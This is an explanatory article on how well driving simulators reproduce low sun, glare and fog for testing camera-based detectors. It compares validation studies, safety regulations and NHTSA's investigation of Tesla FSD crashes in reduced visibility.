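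To draw shadows, the program usually renders the scene from the sun's direction and stores the distance to the nearest surface in each cell of a grid. A point on the road is in shadow if the surface recorded in its cell is closer to the sun. If 2,048 cells span 200 m, each is about 10 cm wide. With the sun 10° above the horizon, a cell covers a 56 cm length of road, so the ends of shadows become ragged and the shadow of a thin pole can break up. Game engines use finer grids near the camera, which moves these errors farther from it.

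The simplest simulated lighting gives every shadow a sharp edge. Outdoors, with the sun 10° above the horizon, the edge of the shadow of a pedestrian's head fades out over about half a metre of road, because the sun is a disc rather than a point. A detector that mistakes shadow edges for lane markings might therefore fail more often in the simulator than on the road.

A common shortcut is to copy reflections from the rendered image itself. A wet road can then reflect only what is in that image, so a traffic light just above the top edge has no reflection. Many programs also calculate indirect light in advance for one sun position. If the tester moves the sun without repeating that calculation, the direct light changes but the indirect light stays the same.

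Path tracing covers all these effects in one calculation, but its random error falls only with the square root of the number of paths. If 100 paths per pixel leave 10% noise, reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 paths. A 1,440 × 720 pixel image with 1,000 paths per pixel needs about a billion paths, and a closed-loop test may need 30 images a second. Path tracing therefore suits fixed sets of test images better than interactive driving. Some newer engines trace a few rays per pixel and smooth away the noise, but the smoothing can also blur small, distant objects.

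Neither method corrects errors in its inputs. If the sky given to a path tracer lacks the sun's disc, the path tracer will accurately render a street without direct sunlight.

### Comparing light with light

A tester can compare a simulator with reality at three levels: the light, the image statistics, and the mistakes a model makes on the images. At the first, radiometric level, the tester compares simulated light, or the sensor values it produces, with measurements.

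*Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box* (2021) compared real and simulated images of a small box containing known lights and coloured surfaces. The researchers photographed the box with a Google Pixel 4a phone and simulated the phone's raw sensor data. In both the photographs and the simulation, the lamp saturated the sensor, and the side of a cube turned red from light reflected by the red wall next to it. The researchers compared blur, colour and noise in small regions, since they didn't expect every pixel to match.

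Noise is one of the easier properties to check. *TaCOS* (2024), a study of camera design, compared photographs of grey bars taken under controlled light with simulated images of the same target. The real and simulated curves of pixel variation against brightness agreed well.

*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) calls validating the full system impractical because someone would have to rebuild every photographed scene. The team instead checked the sensor, lens, materials and sky spectra separately. This can miss errors in how the parts fit together, such as counting the sun's light twice.

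### Comparing image statistics

Statistical measures compare pictures without measuring the light. One of the simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which needs a real and a simulated image of the same view. With MSE as the mean squared difference between their pixel values, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255²/MSE)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a closer match between the simulated and real images. Suppose a distant red traffic lamp covers 25 pixels in an image of one million, and the simulator changes those pixels by 200 levels, so the lamp looks unlit. The mean squared error (MSE) is 25 × 200²/1,000,000, or 1, and the PSNR is 48 decibels. If the simulator instead keeps the lamp lit but makes the whole image 10 levels too bright, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28 decibels, 20 decibels lower than for the image missing the red light.

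The Fréchet inception distance, used earlier to judge LightSim, compares whole sets of images and needs no matching pairs. A network converts each image into a list of features, and the measure compares their averages and spread. If there were only one feature, with mean m and standard deviation s, the distance would be

FID = (m_real − m_sim)² + (s_real − s_sim)²

For a feature that responds to dark streaks on the road, the distance between the simulated and real images is zero if the streaks are equally common and equally varied in both sets, even if every simulated shadow wrongly points towards the sun. The distance also grows if one set contains more buses or wider streets, so a large distance may not be due to the lighting.

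### Comparing failures

Functional measures compare how a perception model performs on real and simulated images. Comparing average scores is not enough. Suppose a detector looks for one pedestrian in each of 100 real scenes and in its simulated copy. It finds 80 real pedestrians and 80 simulated ones. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Relation between the misses | Found in both | Missed in both | Agreement | Real misses also seen in simulation |
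|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenes | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 68% | 4 of 20 |
| Never the same scene | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0 of 20 |

The last row could describe a simulator with a clean lens and badly modelled clothing. Outdoors, the detector misses 20 people in glare. In the simulator, it detects those 20 but misses 20 others at noon. Both averages are 80%, but a developer who fixed the simulated failures would not fix the outdoor ones.

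Agreement between simulated and real results also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance, because the results would still agree in 68% of scenes if the misses were unrelated. The real-room test in *3DB* (2021), which presents a tool for finding weaknesses in vision models, makes the chance rate easy to calculate. For each household object, the researchers took five rendered scenes the model had got right and five it had got wrong, then recreated them in a real room. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, chance would give 50% agreement. The actual agreement was 85%, which means that many of the simulated failures also occurred in the real room.

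*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares 53 rendered scenes with recreations inside a real vehicle. The model's answers were right in both versions or wrong in both 89% of the time. This may be weaker evidence than the high figure suggests, because a model that was right 90% of the time in each version would reach 82% agreement even if its errors were unrelated. The scenes also show the cabin, so they provide no evidence about roads or low sun.

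Another option is to compare the model's two outputs directly, without the true labels. *CADSim* (2023) reports the IoU between the boxes a detector draws on simulated and real images of the same vehicle. This measures how similarly the detector responds to the two images, but both boxes can be wrong even when the IoU is high.

### Synscapes

Synscapes, the 2018 dataset of path-traced street scenes, was an early attempt to relate realism to a network's scores. The table gives the mIoU in percent for the two Cityscapes-trained networks that Wrenninge and Unger tested. The last column is recalculated without five classes, for reasons explained below.

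| Test images | Source | DeepLab | FRRN | DeepLab, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Photographs | 78.8 | 68.3 | 80.3 |
| Synscapes | Path tracing | 63.6 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Game | 45.8 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Synthia | Virtual town in a game engine | 23.9 | 18.0 | 29.9 |

Wrenninge and Unger call this order suggestive rather than proof, but in their conclusion they describe their results as a whole as strong evidence that realism matters.

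The scores for single classes show how much scene content affects the comparison. A network trained on the game images scored almost zero on those same images for poles, bicycles and trains, and one trained on Synthia scored zero for terrain, trucks and trains. The two datasets probably contain few usable examples or labels for these classes. Excluding all five classes leaves the order unchanged but reduces DeepLab's advantage on Synscapes over the game images from 17.8 points to 12.3.

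Differences in content also explain much of the gap between Synscapes and photographs. DeepLab scored 16% to 24% for trucks, buses and trains in Synscapes, compared with more than 80% for each in Cityscapes. Leaving these three classes out of the average reduces the gap from 15.2 points to 5.9. The trucks and buses are lit by the same simulated sun as everything else, so their shapes or their small number of designs are a more likely cause than the lighting.

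A second experiment did the reverse, training DeepLab on synthetic images and testing it on real photographs. It scored 50.4% after training on Synscapes, 32.2% after training on the game images and 32.7% after training on Synthia. This makes it less likely that Synscapes did well as a test set only because it was easy. But the game images were no better than Synthia for training, although they had produced much higher scores as test images, so a single ranking by realism does not fit both results.

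The measured gap also depends on which real photographs are used. A vehicle and pedestrian detector trained on KITTI, another German driving dataset, had an average precision of 0.456 on KITTI and only 0.206 on Synscapes. Wrenninge and Unger designed Synscapes to resemble Cityscapes, and they note that KITTI differs from Cityscapes in contrast and the number of cars. Part of the drop therefore comes from differences between KITTI and Cityscapes rather than from simulation.

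They also examined which scene settings affected DeepLab most. The program chose each setting independently, so images with a low sun had about the same mix of traffic and road types as those with a high sun. To test a setting, they divided 24,000 images into 64 groups according to that setting and measured how the score for each class changed across the groups. The height of the sun and the car's speed, which sets the motion blur, had the strongest effects. Blur mainly lowered the scores for poles, walls and fences. A sun near the horizon reduced contrast across the whole image, although automatic exposure kept the image from getting darker.

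Wrenninge and Unger did not check this analysis against photographs sorted by sun height, so it applies only to simulated images. To isolate the effect of path tracing, they would also have needed to render the same streets with a game engine.

### DIVP

The Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP) is a Japanese simulator based on measurements of materials and light. Japan's Cabinet Office says the consortium behind it consists of three universities and ten companies, including Sony's sensor division and the parts maker Denso. The consortium aims to simulate real phenomena closely enough to replace some real experiments.

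*VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by DIVP and its German partner project, explains how the consortium checks the camera model. The engineers first measure the spectrum and brightness of a light source in a laboratory. On a test track, they add background light and reflections from the road, and compare the camera's red, green and blue values. They move to public roads only after the simpler tests succeed.

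DIVP's *Driving Intelligence Validation Platform Research Result Report FY2018-2022* compares the brightness of objects in simulated and real camera images. Simulated objects were 0.9 to 1.2 times as bright as real ones in sunshine and 1.1 to 1.4 times as bright at night. In one night test, the engineers put matt panels 5 m in front of a car and lit them with its main beam. The simulation, which used the headlamps' measured light pattern, was 21% too bright in red, 9% in green and 13% in blue.

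These errors are small compared with the factor of two that Bruneton found for Preetham's sky. Aust and colleagues add that real measurements from a vehicle vary by about 20%, so the engineers could not confirm a closer match. But a 20% error can still matter for faint objects. If a pedestrian is 20% brighter than the background, and the simulator makes the pedestrian 10% too dark and the background 20% too bright, the pedestrian ends up 10% darker than the background.

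The night values are all above 1, which makes the test slightly too easy. In the earlier noise example, 1.4 times the light would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.9 to 3.7.

The team tested a traffic signal on a public road with the sun behind the signal. A segmentation network failed to recognise the signal in both the real and the simulated images. Few validations provide such direct evidence about low sun. However, a simulator that hid every traffic light would pass the same test, so the comparison also needs sun angles at which the network recognises the signal in real images.

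The results for bad weather are less complete. DIVP reports that it verified eight of nine kinds of perception failure seen on public roads, but six of the nine concern lidar or radar. The one it could not verify is a camera failure, the loss of contrast in fog or in spray from other vehicles. A fog model existed, but its computing time was still a problem, and snow was a goal for later years. These figures come from the consortium, which began offering the simulator commercially in 2021, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

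### A detector as judge

DIVP's method requires detailed measurements of each scene. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) presents a less demanding method that doesn't need exact pairs of real and simulated images. It compares how well a detector locates similar objects in the two kinds of images.

The objects were 3.8 cm red and green cones that marked a path for a small autonomous car in a laboratory. For each cone, the program takes a patch of 120 × 120 pixels and searches the real and simulated images for patches in which labelled cones occupy nearly the same area. It then collects the IoU of the detector's box for each matching cone, grouping the values from real and simulated images separately.

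The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group. If two real cones both have an IoU of 0.8 and two simulated ones have 0.6 and 1.0, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.2. The distance can show some differences that comparing averages would miss, but it doesn't show whether the detector fails on the same cones in both groups.

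Researchers trained one detector on real images and another on simulated ones. The detector trained on real images behaved almost identically on both kinds, so the simulation was a good test of it. The detector trained on simulated images behaved very differently on the two. A simulator can therefore be adequate for testing one detector but misleading for another of the same design.

Only about half of the cones in the real and simulated sets had a similar partner in the other set, so the results don't cover the rest, which included more complicated arrangements. Matching individual image pairs would have made the comparison sensitive to small camera misalignments. When Elmquist and colleagues shifted the simulated camera by about 1 cm and 1°, the detector's scores on individual cones changed noticeably, but the distribution of scores hardly changed.

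The simulation also left out noise, blur and indirect light, which suggests that the detector trained on real images didn't need them to find cones. That result comes from evenly lit rooms, which don't have the problems of direct sun.

### Digital twins of roads and test tracks

Recent projects use digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular places, to create matching real and simulated scenes at a much larger scale. The survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a complete virtual copy of Mcity, an American test site for automated vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a study that evaluated a pedestrian detector in fog using both the real PAVIN fog and rain platform and its digital twin.

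*DrivIng* (2026) pairs recordings from a real route with a copy of that route in CARLA. The copy has more than 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs, all at their true coordinates. For each recorded moment, a program places simulated vehicles where the real ones were, so a tester can compare the real and simulated camera images directly. The program chooses each vehicle by type and size, so a black car could have a white counterpart. In a test of low sun, that difference in paint could matter more than an error in the simulated sky.

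A simulated scene can look different from a real one even when everything is in the correct position. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that rendered images still differed considerably from real ones after careful reconstruction, because of the limits of the rendering software. The team therefore trained a generative model to make the rendered views look more real. They evaluated the output with image measures such as PSNR, and separately tested whether detectors trained on real images respond to the generated frames as they do to real ones.

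A study of roadside lidar shows why engineers should check what a digital twin contains before concluding that its physics is wrong. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) found that four differences determined the score of a detector trained only on simulated data. The twins contained no walking pedestrians, their frames had about 220,000 measured points compared with 50,000 in the test data, their objects were smaller and had tighter boxes than the real labels, and one twin was out of position relative to the real sensor. Three of these have direct equivalents in camera tests: missing kinds of object, different labelling habits and a misplaced camera.

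The team corrected the simulated data and measured the gain on real validation frames. On separate test frames, corrections of systematic differences typically kept a quarter to three-quarters of that gain, while choices fitted to a few objects made the results worse. Adjusting a simulated sky until a detector's score matches one recorded afternoon could cause the same problem, so the adjusted sky needs to be checked against a recording from another day.

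### How much realism a test needs

Wrenninge and Unger argue for as much realism as possible, because they found no sign that networks learn to ignore the difference between rendered and real images. Elmquist and colleagues judge a simulator by whether the perception model responds to its images as it does to real ones, and say the images usually don't need to match at every pixel. *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* describes an approach between these two, in which experts set up random scenes whose statistics resemble real data, then vary the physics settings and compare the conclusions with real results.

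Crude but varied lighting is easiest to justify when a developer only needs to rank models. Simple corruptions of photographs give a useful ranking for bad weather overall, but a poor one for fog and night. Varying the light over a wide range also reduces the chance that a model does well because of one quirk of the simulator.

Varying the simulated lighting helps only if the variations include the effect that causes the failure. Suppose detector A misses 4% of pedestrians without glare and 30% with it, while detector B misses 6% and 12%. If the simulator models a clean lens, A could still rank first after tests at a thousand sun positions, because none of them would produce the stray light that causes glare. Adding even a rough model of a dirty windscreen could reverse the ranking, while more accurate reflections from buildings probably would not.

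A pass or fail decision at a stated sun angle requires a more accurate simulation than a ranking does. The decision depends on the strength of the glare, so the simulated sun's brightness, the dirt on the glass and the camera's exposure must be close to their real values. Path tracing the rest of the street matters less, unless reflections or shaded objects determine the result.

Paired recordings could show how many of a given detector's real misses a simulator reproduces, but testers would need many scenes. Suppose the simulator reproduces 90% of the misses. Measuring that share to within about 6 percentage points takes roughly 100 real misses. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten in low sun, collecting 100 misses takes about 1,000 low-sun scenes, each with a simulated copy.

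## Lighting and weather in safety rules and in crashes on the road

Safety rules rarely require makers to compare a detector's failures in simulated low sun with its failures in real low sun. Some require them to consider glare, but rules that set a fixed driving test usually specify full daylight or darkness and exclude driving towards or away from a low sun.

### Where the rules mention the sun

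| Text | Applies to | Light and weather | Sun angle or glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault | Possible causes of failure | Names glare, sets no angle |
| ISO 34502 (2022) | Test scenarios for motorway automation | Disturbances to perception | Sets no angle |
| ISO 34503 (2023) | Descriptions of the operational design domain | Weather, airborne particles, illumination | Sun's elevation and position |
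| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated driving in motorway lanes | Anything that shortens detection range | Sets no angle |
| US standard FMVSS 127 (2024) | Automatic emergency braking | Daylight and darkness | Excludes low sun ahead or behind |
| Euro NCAP (2026) | Star ratings for new cars | Day and night tests | Earlier protocols exclude direct sun ahead or behind |

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part of the car is working as designed. For example, a car can miss a pedestrian because the sun blinds its camera. The standard calls a circumstance like this glare a triggering condition. Engineers have to list the triggering conditions they know of, test the dangerous ones and search for others, but the standard lets them decide which sun angles to test and what counts as a pass.

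Manufacturers can use the terms in ISO 34503 to state a precise limit, such as "not with the sun ahead and below 10°", but the standard does not require anyone to set one.

The US braking standard is the most exact about light. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and night tests no more than 0.2 lux, which leaves out most of dusk. When the sun is less than 15° above the horizon, testers may not drive within 25° of directly towards or away from it. They also may not test in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke or other airborne particles affect visibility. These restrictions help different laboratories get the same result, but they also let a car pass without facing a low sun. As issued in 2024, the standard applies to new cars from September 2029.

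Regulation No. 157 covers systems that let the driver look away from the road. It requires these systems to detect conditions that shorten their detection range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. Regulation No. 171 covers assistance that a driver has to supervise, and requires makers to describe the system's limits and how it alerts the driver when it reaches them. China published its first mandatory standard for more highly automated cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to Digital Trends (2026), the standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, calls for tests by outside organisations, and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

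### Rules on the credibility of simulation

Regulation No. 157 requires a manufacturer who relies on simulation to show that the simulated results agree with physical tests. The UN's guidelines for assessing automated driving go further, calling for a simulation to be assessed on what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the purpose.

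Suitability is the hardest of these to show for lighting. A simulator that predicts braking distances at noon to within 1% may still model the windscreen as perfectly clean, and the braking result would not reveal this. To support a claim about low sun, a maker would need measurements taken in low sun, such as the photographs DIVP's engineers took of a backlit traffic signal that they also simulated.

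The guidelines don't set a maximum error for the brightness of the sky or the strength of glare. The maker proposes a limit, and the approval authority decides whether to accept it. Two authorities could therefore reach different decisions about the same simulator. For example, one could accept agreement to within 20%, like DIVP's for objects in sunshine, and the other could reject it.

### The NHTSA investigation

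The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the US braking standard, is also investigating crashes in the conditions that the standard's test does not cover. The crashes involve Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view was no longer clear enough.

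NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, citing four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is required before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

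By then there were nine crashes, still with one death. The number of cars covered had grown from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 and included the 2025 and 2026 models. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The investigation had also narrowed. In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. In 2026 it defined the suspected defect as FSD failing to detect that its vision was degraded and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

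NHTSA describes these as concerns raised by the available data. It has not made a final finding of a defect.

### Tesla's replies

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update would not necessarily have prevented those crashes, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds in time. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

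Tesla also described a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" in an April 2025 earnings call, which NHTSA summarises as a claim to eliminate the camera degradation that glare causes. If this means using raw sensor data, it still cannot restore saturated pixels. It would also do little for fog or dust, because the contrast is lost before the light reaches the lens.

Outsiders cannot use published measurements to check the claim. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its low-visibility photon-counting data confidential, arguing that competitors could benefit from it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for data on eight reported incidents.

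### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, and from recognition to an alert. Tesla is asked to give the fog density or visibility range for each figure, which most of the image tests described earlier do not include.

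The request defines reduced visibility as something the car "cannot clear". Ordinary rain and darkness don't count by themselves, because wipers can clear the rain and headlamps can overcome the darkness. A light shining into the camera may not count either if changing the exposure corrects for it. The same sun could therefore count as a reduced-visibility condition when the windscreen is dirty but not when it is clean.

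The agency asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what testing supported the change. It also asks about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The title suggests a comparison with radar, but the contents are not public.

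NHTSA also lists public statements and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If the operational design domain did cover all conditions, it would include low sun, and a test would have to require the system to drive safely then instead of promptly handing over control.

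Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon-counting and the individual crashes. The detection distances and the counts of right and wrong warnings were still due in August. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline shows no recall from the investigation.

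In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of drivers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather. It also says that the system monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving modes. If drivers look away more in those modes, they will need earlier warnings.

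### Testing the warning

A detector that fails in glare is less dangerous if the car detects the problem and slows down or alerts the driver in time. Testers can therefore also measure how often a visibility monitor misses a degraded view and how often it warns when the detector is working well.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 minutes of daytime driving include 28 with a low sun straight ahead. For simplicity, this example assumes that the detector is unreliable in those 28 minutes and reliable in all the others. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical monitor. The sensitive setting catches 95% of the unreliable minutes and warns needlessly in 1% of the reliable ones. The strict setting catches 60% and warns needlessly in 0.1%.

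| Setting | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 27 | 1 | 100 |
| Strict | 17 | 11 | 10 |

With the sensitive setting, almost four in five warnings are needless, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The strict setting is less annoying but misses 11 minutes of glare. Overall accuracy does not show this difference well, because even a monitor that never warned would be right 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the sensitive setting.

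That is a good reason to ask for all four counts (correct warnings, missed warnings, needless warnings, and cases where no warning was needed or given), as NHTSA does for two versions of Tesla's software. NHTSA also asks which changes since April 2023 reduced needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of missed cases.

To count either error, the tester has to decide when a view is degraded. The tester should call it degraded when the distance at which the detector is reliable is shorter than the distance the car needs to stop. This is better than judging by how hazy the picture looks, because a detector may work in a hazy view and fail in a crisp one with a saturated patch. With the formula used in the stop sign tests and a reaction time of 1 second, a car at 100 km/h on dry asphalt needs 81 m to stop. If fog cuts the detector's reliable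 range to 60 m, the view is degraded at 100 km/h but just good enough at 80 km/h.

Timing matters as much as the count. A driver who takes 1 second to brake needs 81 m to stop from 100 km/h. The car covers that distance in 2.9 seconds at full speed, so the alert must come at least 2.9 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. An alert 1 second before impact leaves this driver no time to brake, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs an even earlier alert. A monitor should therefore respond to fog or glare before there is an obstacle that the system could fail to detect.

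Tests also have to run the monitor and the detector together. If each fails in 10% of low-sun approaches and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1%. If both use the same saturated pixels, they may fail on the same approaches, and both could fail in as many as 10%.

Simulated fog suits this kind of test because the tester knows the exact visibility and can lower it step by step until the warning appears. Simulated glare is riskier because, if the simulated lens is clean, the detector may keep working, and a monitor that gives no warning then looks correct.

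Needless warnings are harder to provoke in a simulator, because they may come from things nobody thought to model, such as a white lorry filling the view or snow on both sides of the road. Measuring their rate takes many hours of ordinary driving. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor warns needlessly less than once in 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours of driving with no needless warnings.

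### What the crashes can tell a tester

The nine crashes show that a driving system on sale can lose sight of the road ahead in fairly common outdoor conditions without giving a timely warning. Testers can reproduce specific situations from these crashes, such as approaching a vehicle ahead in glare or dust. Neither ACDC nor RoboBEV includes glare or dust.

The nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often FSD fails in glare, fog and dust. The calculation also needs the distance driven with FSD in those conditions, and NHTSA has asked only for monthly mileage by driving mode, with no breakdown by weather. The count of nine is probably also too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Seven of the nine reports came from mandatory crash reports or the media, two from Tesla and none from owners' complaints.

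A crash also requires both FSD and the driver to fail, since the driver is meant to be watching. If FSD fails to detect glare and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Unassisted drivers also crash in low sun, and nobody can say whether FSD does better or worse without knowing their crash rate in the same conditions.

Tesla's figure of three in nine, which comes from its own analysis, is just as uncertain. The nine crashes are not a random sample, and even if they were, the share the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

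The crashes also do not show whether laboratory tests would have predicted them, because Tesla's test results are not public. One way to find out would be to rebuild each crash in a simulator and run the software version the car had at the time, with and without the recorded glare or dust. If the system loses track of the vehicle ahead only when the glare or dust is present, the simulator has reproduced a known failure. The simulated car would also have to avoid collisions on similar drives that ended safely, because otherwise a simulator that made driving harder than it really is could pass the test. An outside laboratory would need the camera recordings, the software and the vehicle logs, but Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep much of its incident data confidential.
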